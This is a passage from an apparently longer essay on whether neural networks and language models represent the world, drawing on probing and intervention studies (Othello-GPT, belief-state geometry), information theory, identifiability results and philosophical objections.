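Shared structure between a network's activations and the world seems more promising, and researchers had already found some. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts containing colour words, and compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which similar colours lie close together. The similarities among the activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" had a modest but statistically significant match with the similarities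 among the colours, although the models had never processed an image. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Along one direction, the activation for an event named in a prompt fell between those for earlier and later events.

Neither result settles whether the models represent colours and places. The way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how the colours are related. A model might exploit only the match between its states and these patterns of word use, and its states would then match the colours as a side effect. Williams argues that this explanation must be ruled out before anyone can credit a text-only model with representing the world.

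How to exclude it depends on the model's task, which in turn depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would have failed at naming the capital but succeeded at predicting what people write. Initial training rewards only prediction. Many chatbots are then trained further using the judgments of human raters, who prefer helpful and truthful answers, and Williams holds that this makes truth part of what counts as success for such a model. Even a model trained only to predict might represent the facts in order to make its predictions, for instance to work out what someone bad at geography would say.

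Williams proposes an experiment that could settle this question. The most common word pairings sometimes differ from the facts. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. Adding the same list while the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So these models do respond to relations between activations. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) shifted the activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its true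 coordinates. Shifting them away made two models markedly worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only a little. But they varied only the fit with real geography, and a fit with word statistics might have mattered as much or more. They also scored answers for truth, although both models were trained only on prediction. These results do not show that text-only models represent the world, although the octopus argument fails to prove that they cannot.

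### Othello-GPT

A board game makes the problem easier to study because the researcher knows the "world" exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change the owner of discs placed much earlier.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, and it was given no rules, colours or information about which squares adjoin. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On games it had not seen, the first version's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time and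 the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memory could not explain this. They also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and it still erred only 0.02 per cent of the time in tests.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent. A probe that was a small two-layer network cut the error to 1.7 per cent on the seventh of the model's eight layers. On an untrained version of the model, the same kind of probe never got below 25 per cent, so the probe was not computing the board by itself.

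The next step was to change the board state represented inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with a story in which someone listening to an Othello game calls out legal moves, and the players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the current position. A player could test whether the listener relies on the seeds by swapping one and waiting for the next call. Similarly, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for a single square. They repeated this at each later layer because the network otherwise tended to undo the change. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included as errors. The network averaged 2.68 errors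 per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

The researchers also tried positions that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because these positions are unreachable, I find this the most telling result in the study.

A network that relied only on statistics about which moves follow which would have none for them. So for this small world, the experiment nearly rules out the rival explanation that Williams worries about.

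The experiment has limits, however. A list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so the network only had to compute something its input already fixed, whereas a sentence that mentions Tokyo does not determine where Tokyo is. A program also generated the 20 million games, so there was no physical board to represent. The network's states represent a position in an abstract game, and Newman's point applies to any claim that they represent something more concrete.

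### A model of the board or a collection of local rules?

The linear probes failed because of the categories the researchers had chosen. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a linear probe works, and simple vector arithmetic can change the network's representation of the board. A researcher who had tried only "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

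A dispute followed about how the network computes the state of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount that Jennifer Lin and colleagues traced part of the computation in 2024. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule does not apply elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers then have to correct it. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has no compact algorithm for Othello, only a great many such rules.

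This is less of a conflict than it seems, because the local rules describe how the network computes the same board that the probes read and the interventions change. The design of a transformer also makes a tidy algorithm difficult. An early layer has no access to the board that a late layer computed for the previous move, so the network has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves each time.

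The rules affect how far the representation can be trusted. Cao and colleagues report Keyon Vafa and colleagues' finding that the version trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Yet probes by Li, Hopkins and colleagues had read the board from that version with an error of only 9.4 per cent. A probe can thus succeed on a network that does not determine legal moves from the board alone. The version trained on random games did not have this fault, probably because random play covers far more of the game.

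Later work by Cao and colleagues looked at rules as well as positions. They found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can tell legal moves from illegal ones, and can tell illegal moves onto occupied squares from those that trap no discs. The network still gives illegal moves some probability, rising to 7.1 per cent in total near the end of a game. The probe results are correlations, and the study does not test whether the network uses the information the probes detect.

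*MetaOthello* (2026), by Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato, provides causal evidence from networks that learned more than one variant of Othello. The networks represent the board in largely the same way for games with different rules, and a probe trained on one game can be used to change the network's representation of the board in another. When two games differ only in that one has scrambled notation, their representations are identical up to a rotation. This is hard to explain if the states are about the notation.

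Not every such network represents its world square by square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises the puzzle by the larger units to which the rules apply, not by individual cells. A researcher who looked only for cells could have missed this representation.

### When has a network learned a world model?

Li and colleagues' 2025 criteria for world models help to identify which properties Othello-GPT has and which it lacks. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input, and "emergent" if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the model predicts, and causally complete if it fully determines the output. They call a model that works only in some situations "local", and suspect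 that no one will find more than local models in a general-purpose system.

The network did not have to learn, in this sense, whether an Othello square is occupied, because a simple function of the input can check whether the square's name has appeared. It did have to learn the colour of the disc. The two-layer probe failed on a randomly weighted network, which Li and colleagues suggest as a control. The board representation also seems to be emergent, since the output contains only scores for the next move and many different boards allow the same moves. The interventions show that the representation is causal. It is probably not complete, because some neurons respond to how far the game has progressed, whatever the position. Li and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT combines a world model with brittle heuristics, so that the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

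They are more doubtful about Gurnee and Tegmark's maps. Tables of how often words occur near one another already contain a rough linear model of geography and of relations such as country and capital. If a network's input consisted of such tables, a map in its activations would not be an achievement. But a language model's input is text, and a prompt that mentions Tokyo contains neither coordinates nor word counts, so the model must have stored the relevant regularities in its weights during training. In any case, whether a map was learned depends on how much work the network has done, not on whether the map is about the world. A map traced from an atlas is still a map of the world, even though the person who traced it has learned little geography.

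### Can a language model tell the improbable from the impossible?

Text contains a lot of fantasy, and it mentions unusual events more often than they happen. A model that represents the world as well as what people write should be able to tell the two apart. Lepori, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) with four kinds of event: chilling a drink with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable).

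They took pairs of sentences that differed in such a detail, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each pair of categories. They then classified two new sentences by checking which one lay further along the direction. In models with at least two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this did as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the models gave the sentences. It did worse in smaller models. The distinctions appeared in a consistent order during training, with inconceivable events separated from the rest first and improbable events separated from impossible ones last.

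The directions matched people's judgments too. For Gemma-2-9B, Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict what share of participants would call an event possible:

| Someone is about to... | Participants | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

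Crude word statistics cannot explain these results. The sentences used to find the directions were about equally rare in all four categories, and one test set contained pairs of sentences with the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that adding the directions to a model's activations steers what it writes, which suggests the model uses them.

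A subtler pattern in language might still explain the result. The statistical model was also fitted to human answers, so its success shows agreement with people, not with the facts. Nearly half the participants thought that nobody could stay awake for five days, but the Californian schoolboy Randy Gardner stayed awake for eleven in the winter of 1963–64. To find out whether a model represents what is possible or what people believe is possible, researchers would need many cases where the two differ.

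### Is the question a mistake?

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to ask what a network's states are about. *Rejecting Cognitivism* bases its case on phenomenology, the tradition that describes experience as it is lived and sets aside whether an external world exists. In one of its examples, taken from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a blind man with a new cane may have to work out the shape of an object from the pressure on his hand. Once he is used to the cane, he feels the object at its tip without inference. His past experience has settled into a habit, like sediment, without leaving separate records. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus summed up the general idea as "the best model of the world is the world itself". Training a network is similar on this account, because each example slightly adjusts the weights and none is stored as a symbol. If an engineer can use the activations as representations,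 they are representations for the engineer.

The slogan suits a driver, who can always look at the road again, but not Othello-GPT, which has no board to look at. Anything Othello-GPT does that depends on the position must therefore depend on an internal state. The interventions also make it hard to maintain that this state represents the board only to the engineer, since changing it changes the network's moves. The paper mainly argues not against representation in general but against the idea that networks contain symbols that each stand for one thing, like those on a Turing machine's tape. Yetman's conditions do not require symbols, and a habit spread over thousands of weights could meet them.

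Setting aside the external world also has a drawback. The paper describes a network that fails on upside-down faces as having a poor grip on its data. That may be a good description, but if we make no claims about the world beyond experience, we cannot also say that the robot's plan is wrong about the wall.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, objects on different grounds, drawn from Robert Brandom's inferentialism. On this theory, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge and that the speaker must be able to give reasons for. What a sentence represents depends on its role in this practice, so representation cannot give the practice its meaning. Fenoglio argues that a language model takes on no commitments and is accountable to nobody, so its internal states, however detailed, are artefacts that acquire meaning when people interpret them.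 If Fenoglio is right, Z neither distorts the world nor gives access to it until somebody treats it as a claim.

Fenoglio considers the reply that some world models are selective in the same way as human understanding. For example, JEPA, an architecture proposed by Yann LeCun, discards details that do not help with prediction. Fenoglio answers that the designer decides what helps by setting the system's objectives, and that nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct. He argues that more capable models would not change this, because models lack a position in a social practice, not an ability.

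The argument is strongest for chatbots that human raters have trained to be truthful. By Williams's own account, the standard of success for these models comes from people who judge what the answers mean. The argument is weaker as a claim about all representation. Natural selection set the frog's standard of success, and the frog did not choose it any more than a network chooses its objective. Frogs also don't give reasons or answer to a community. Yet a frog that snaps at ash seems to have got something wrong. An inferentialist can say that this is a different and lesser kind of error than a false assertion. But the robot makes the same kind of error at the mirror, and that kind of error is enough to support a charge of distortion.

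## What must a representation keep, and does the data fix a single one?

An internal state can be about the world and still carry very little information about it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information the state carries and so gives "distortion" an exact meaning. The theory also implies that every system that predicts a stream of data as well as possible must keep certain information. It does not determine the form of that information, and researchers disagree about how much else about a representation the data can determine.

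### What a network can lose and cannot gain

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner approaches a door that is equally likely to be open or shut. Let W be the door's state, and let X be a sensor's two readings of it. Each reading is correct with probability 0.9, and errors in the two readings are independent.

Before the readings, there is one bit of uncertainty about the door. The mutual information I(W;X) is the amount of that uncertainty the readings remove. The readings agree 82 per cent of the time, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, they cancel out and the whole bit remains. The average uncertainty left is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so I(W;X) is 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 bits.

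Nothing the robot does with the readings can raise this figure. It computes its internal state Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing about the door for anyone who already has X. Therefore

I(W;X) = I(W;Z) + I(W;X|Z).

The last term is the information about W that the readings would add for someone who had only Z. It cannot be negative, so I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X). This result, the data processing inequality, supports the filter view's point that later layers cannot recover a difference that Z has lost. It also means that no internal state can carry more information about W than the sensor readings do. If a mirror and a doorway produce identical images, no Z computed from those images can distinguish them, so the failure is not due to the network's representation.

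The data processing inequality doesn't account for how hard information is to use, so a network can still do useful work by making information easier to use. An encrypted photograph, for example, carries as much information as the original but is much harder to use. A layer that turns pixels into a floor plan adds no information about the room, but it allows a simple later layer to use the plan for steering.

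### Leaving things out without losing anything

The robot could store only the number of "open" readings (zero, one or two) instead of both readings. The count omits the order of the readings when they disagree, but that order carries no information about whether the door is open. A summary Z is a sufficient statistic for a quantity W if it keeps everything the input X carries about W, so that I(W;Z) = I(W;X).

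| What the robot stores | Total information (bits) | Information about the door (bits) | Wrong guesses about the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings, in order | 1.68 | 0.742 | 10% |
| How many were "open" | 1.50 | 0.742 | 10% |
| The first reading only | 1.00 | 0.531 | 10% |

The count drops 0.18 bits of detail but loses no information about the door, so leaving something out doesn't always distort. The count does lose other information, so an engineer can't use it to work out which reading was faulty.

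The count is also a minimal sufficient statistic, which means the robot could compute it from any other sufficient statistic. Its three values give different probabilities that the door is open (1.2, 50 and 98.8 per cent), so merging any two values would lose information. The robot could instead store the probability or a colour (red, amber or green), but either would only relabel the same summary.

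### Distortion needs a measure of error

Keeping only the first reading loses 0.211 bits of information about the door. Whether this matters depends on what counts as an error. If the robot only has to guess whether the door is open, and all wrong guesses are equally bad, the second reading does not help. With one reading the robot is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With two it is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, because both readings are wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and in another 9 per cent they disagree and the robot guesses wrong by tossing a coin.

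Now suppose the robot loses five points for driving into a shut door and one point for waiting in front of an open one. With a single reading, the best policy is to trust it, which loses 0.30 points on average. With the count, the robot can also wait whenever the readings disagree, which reduces the average loss to 0.12 points. An internal state that keeps only a single reading is therefore as good as possible by one measure of error but poor by another.

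Shannon's rate-distortion function builds in this choice. Let d(x, z) be a score for how bad it is to have z when the input was x. Then

R(D) = the smallest I(X;Z) for which the average of d(X, Z) is at most D.

If a fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and every wrong answer is equally bad, perfect accuracy requires one bit, an error rate of 10 per cent requires 0.531 bits, and an error rate of 50 per cent requires none. The rate-distortion function is undefined until someone chooses the distortion measure, d. A representation is distorted only relative to such a measure, and an engineer may care about a different measure from the error that training reduced.

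Language models usually train on average surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If q is the probability that the robot's later layers assign to the state of the door when they receive Z, its average surprise is the sum of three amounts:

H(W|X) + [I(W;X) − I(W;Z)] + the average divergence of q from the true probabilities given Z.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. A robot that keeps only the first reading and treats it as 99 per cent reliable has an average surprise of 0.677 bits. The sensor accounts for 0.258 bits of this, the missing second reading for 0.211 and overconfidence for 0.208. Only the 0.211 bits from the missing reading are information that Z has lost.

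Mutual information doesn't measure whether reports are true, so a miswired sensor that reports "open" for shut doors and "shut" for open ones carries exactly as much information as a correctly wired one. The robot will make mistakes if its later layers treat the reports as correct, but not if those layers reverse the labels.

### Tracking what cannot be observed

A door that stays put is an easy case, but language models predict sequences, and the process that produces a sequence changes state as it runs. Researchers often study this with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols must infer the machine's current state from them.

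Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats the cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts by giving each of the three stages a probability of one third. If the first symbol is 1, the next stage is the random digit with probability two thirds and the fixed 0 with probability one third. Such a list of probabilities over hidden states is a belief state. In general, if η is the current list, then after the symbol x the new one is

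η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move between states that emits x, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

An observer who has received 0 and then 1 should expect 0 or 1 next with equal probability, and so should one who has received 1 and then 0. But their belief states differ. The symbol after next is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-in-four chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that merged the two pasts would predict the next symbol equally well but make worse predictions one step later. The belief state is a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, and the best possible predictor must preserve every distinction between pasts that imply different futures.

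This is the strongest formal sense in which a representation is the only possible one. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream, so no particular hidden states are required, but the distinctions between pasts are the same whichever model one picks. These distinctions concern only the stream. If two worlds would always produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, the best prediction does not require telling them apart.

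### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on streams from such machines and looked for belief states in the activations. One machine, Mess3, has three symbols and three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. When they fitted a linear probe from the 64 activations at the last layer to the ideal observer's three probabilities, the fractal appeared in the probe's outputs. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not producing the fractal by itself.

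A second machine emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched the ideal distances (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (an R² of 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol, although it was trained only to make that prediction. No single layer contained the whole pattern, which the researchers recovered only by combining all the layers.

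The theory requires a representation to keep the information but does not specify how to encode it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand in 2024. It solves the two-bits task perfectly, but a linear probe does not find the belief states in it. The mathematics of prediction therefore did not guarantee that training would lead to a linear code, which is an empirical finding. The proof that a perfect predictor must store this information applies to recurrent networks, which carry a running state forward. A transformer can reread the whole text at every step, so for transformers the claim is a hypothesis that the experiments support.

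A transformer's design does shape the route to the belief state. According to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, attention in a one-layer network treats each earlier symbol as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the corrections:

Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S)],

where S is the hidden state and zₛ the symbol at position s. Applied to two "open" readings of the door, this rule gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, which is not even a probability, when the right answer is 0.988. Correspondingly, the activations after attention form a different fractal from the ideal one. The next block then transforms them into nearly the ideal shape. An inspector who looked only at the middle of this network would find a distorted belief state, and could predict the distortion from the way attention works.

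### Splitting the world into parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on tokens generated by five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional space of hidden states. Every token combined one symbol from each process, but the network received only an arbitrary number for the combination. A joint belief state over all five processes would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need only 5 × 2 = 10 and lose no information, because the processes are independent. In the trained network, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with the 135 that the joint code would have needed.

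The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes a code that represents each process separately lose information. A token that fits one process well is more likely to be genuine, and therefore better evidence about the other four, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise they later used more dimensions, as training continued to penalise the lost information, and with light noise they stayed near ten. This is a systematic distortion because, for a time, the network represents correlated beliefs as independent and predicts less well as a result.

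In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the work to agents that react to each other. Their transformers kept a separate belief state for each of two agents, and linear probes could recover both almost perfectly. When the researchers inserted a belief about one agent from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those of an ideal observer with that belief. Not every process they tried allowed such control. In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions increased the ideal belief state from 8 dimensions to about 22, because uncertainty about those actions linked the beliefs about the two agents. A network with less access to the world can therefore need a more complicated representation of it.

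Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe any joint process of this kind as separate agents reacting to each other. There may be several such descriptions of the same process, and they leave open which one a transformer tends to use.

### From toy machines to language models

All these networks trained on streams from simple machines. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six pretrained language models with between two and nine billion parameters. The researchers gave each one a 20,000-letter sequence from one of 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the 40 themselves so that the sequences were unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations, the predictions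 shifted towards those the new belief implied.

Some of the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well. A belief state also includes the next-letter probabilities, so the change in predictions might come from that part alone. They altered the rest of the belief state and detected the change in later layers, but did not show that it affects predictions further ahead.

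Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can write down its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While a language model generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A probe of a small transformer trained on this text had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with access to the writing model. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. This suggests that most of what the probe found came from the transformer's ability to distinguish the eight directions, and only a little from having learned the order in which they change.

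*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for belief states that nobody had deliberately put there. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and looked for groups of items that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such shapes can arise by accident when several items cover different parts of a range. Prediction and intervention together supported a belief state in only one group.

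Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a language model's activations have. The model must therefore compress the belief state and lose some information. Which information it can lose with the least error depends on how error is measured.

### Do the data single out the hidden variables?

People who inspect networks usually hope to find particular variables, such as the height of a lamp in a photograph, and not just the right amount of information. Identifiability is the question of whether even unlimited data could single out one set of variables.

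Suppose a program draws pictures of a lamp from two hidden numbers, its height a and its brightness b. Both follow a standard bell curve, and neither depends on the other. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Like a and b, u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. A second program could start from u and v, recover a and b from them, and draw the same lamp. Each picture is equally probable under both programs, so we can't tell which program made the pictures, however many we have. Together, u and v carry all the information in a and b, but neither u nor v is the lamp's height.

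The problem is general. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, restate an earlier result that an invertible transformation can turn any continuous hidden variables into independent bell curves, which can then be rotated as with the lamp. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that networks cannot separate the factors behind unlabelled data without an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

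### Are hidden variables useful inventions?

One reaction is to stop looking for the true variables. On this view, a network's hidden variables are inventions that help it predict, and not causes of the data. A common type of model assigns a probability to each input x by summing over hidden variables z:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz.

Such a model can fit the data as closely as one likes without z standing for anything. Defenders of this view add that a pen, ink and a scanner caused the image of a handwritten digit, but no digit classifier represents any of them. Causes also come before their effects, whereas a representation summarises how things are at a given time. So a representation can be "true" only in the sense that it supports accurate predictions.

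The statistician Radford Neal replied that the formula implies nothing about causes, but that it is often useful to treat z as a cause. In his example, z is the position, orientation and velocity of an object, and x is a frame from a video camera. If no forces act on the object, its present z is enough to predict its future z, but the present frame is not enough to predict future frames because it does not show how fast the object is moving. Models need hidden variables largely because observations leave out much of the world, and a model can also represent uncertainty about what is missing.

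The defender can correctly answer that position and velocity are themselves summaries of countless particles, but a summary can still be right or wrong about where a ball is. Neal's example and the belief-state experiments both count against the idea that the information is invented, since a predictor without the velocity does worse. But more than one set of variables can carry that information. For an object that moves steadily in a straight line, its position now and its position a second from now would serve as well as position and velocity. A network that used the two positions would have invented a different notation for the same motion.

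### A preference for simplicity

Trained networks tend towards simple functions, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether this tendency could lead the networks to the true variables. They assume that every variable is either 1 or −1. This loses nothing on a computer, which stores all numbers as strings of bits. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product, so ab has degree two.

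Suppose a network replaces the true variables a and b with a and c, where c = ab. The function ab becomes c, which lowers its degree from two to one, but the function b becomes ac, which has degree two. The new variables therefore make one task easier and another harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, no representation that keeps the information is simpler on average than any other.

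If tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up even slightly more often, the network with the lowest total degree recovers those variables as the number of tasks grows, though possibly in a different order or with flipped signs. A single task is not enough, because computing the answer directly is never more complex than learning a general representation first.

This result needs strong assumptions. The network must find the simplest solution exactly, some tasks must require it to output a true variable directly, and the input must fully determine the hidden variables, which rules out the robot's mirror. The network's design must also suit the tasks, since Zhang and colleagues show that an unsuitable notion of simplicity can lead to scrambled variables. But the main assumption is that the tasks are simple in terms of the world's true variables. The proof would work just as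 well for a and c if the tasks were simple in terms of those. It shows that a network can find the variables in which its tasks are simple, but we need a further reason to think that the world runs on those variables.

### What equal predictions settle

A more modest question is whether two networks that make the same predictions must have the same representation at the last layer. Many networks, including language models, turn the input x into a list of numbers f(x) there and compare it with a list g(y) for each possible output y:

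p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

Pick one output y₀ for reference. Then

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two networks give identical probabilities, the left side is the same for both. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) also span the space, these equations determine f(x) once g is known, so f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ is the second network's representation and A is a fixed invertible matrix. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved this for a broad family of networks and found that trained networks come closer to this linear relationship with more data and greater capacity.

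A matrix like A can stretch and rotate a representation, so two networks with equal predictions can differ in what each neuron does and in how far apart two activations are. They still share any property that survives such a change. For example, a linear probe that works on one network has a counterpart that works equally well on the other. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for networks of different sizes, whose representations need only match in the parts that affect the output. They show that, under suitable conditions, a property such as the linear separation of English text from other text holds either in every language model with the same predictions or in none. These results do not constrain earlier layers, which are the subject of much interpretability research.

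Real networks never agree exactly in their predictions, and close agreement guarantees much less about their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to matching their representations. For example, two classifiers could both be almost certain of the right label for every photograph, while one places cats next to dogs and far from lorries, and the other places cats next to lorries and far from dogs. For a picture of a cat, the first gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "lorry" one in a billion, and the second does the reverse. The theorem for exact agreement depends on the ratios between these probabilities, but the probabilities are so small that the differences hardly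 affect the KL divergence.

In practice too, Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, performed about equally well with substantially different representations. They also devised a stricter measure of agreement that takes the unlikely labels into account, and proved that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks agreed more closely by this measure and had more similar representations. Training on the usual measure of error doesn't guarantee such agreement, though larger networks may tend towards it.

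### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks whose outputs match on every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture, and each neuron's activations over all the pixels also form a picture. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed goal. The second had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it in the usual way until it reproduced the skull.

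In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show unrelated patterns, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation because it splits one regularity into several unconnected pieces and mixes features that should vary separately.

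The disorder in the trained network remained when Kumar and colleagues looked along other axes and varied the weights in random directions. They offer this as a reply to the objection that the network has the same tidy features in a rotated form, like the lamp's u and v. But their evidence relies on human judgments of which changes make sense, and visitors had bred the Picbreeder network by choosing images that appealed to them. The comparison also covers only a few pictures.

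The result seems to conflict with the finding of Shai and colleagues, whose networks separated five processes without being instructed to. The difference may come from the data. In the five-process streams, each process varied independently of the others over a great many sequences, so representing them separately was a compact way to predict. The skull is a single fixed picture. Its pixels don't show that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same, and a network can draw it perfectly without representing the mouth and eyes as separate parts.

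The trained skull network makes no error on the measure it was trained on, so by that measure its representation isn't distorted. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent for observation but not for intervention, meaning that they match on everything in the data but differ on what would happen if someone changed a part. Either network can produce the picture, but an engineer who wants to widen the mouth needs the one from Picbreeder.

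## Does training for success favour true representations or merely useful ones?

Training rewards a network for its results, not for the accuracy of its internal states, and natural selection works on animals in much the same way. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman concludes that human perception is almost certainly wrong about the world, and he and his colleagues have tried to prove it mathematically. This extreme form of the filter view concerns animals, but the same question arises for networks trained only to win games or reach goals.

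### Perception as a desktop

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop. A file's icon may be a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue, rectangular or in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides how the computer works and lets people get on with their work. According to the theory, the objects we see are icons of this kind, and perhaps space and time are too.

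*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* accepts the familiar point that our senses leave things out, since humans see only a narrow band of light, but argues that perception is not accurate even within that band. *Interfacing consciousness* claims that, however one observes an apple, the probability that it is really there is almost certainly zero.

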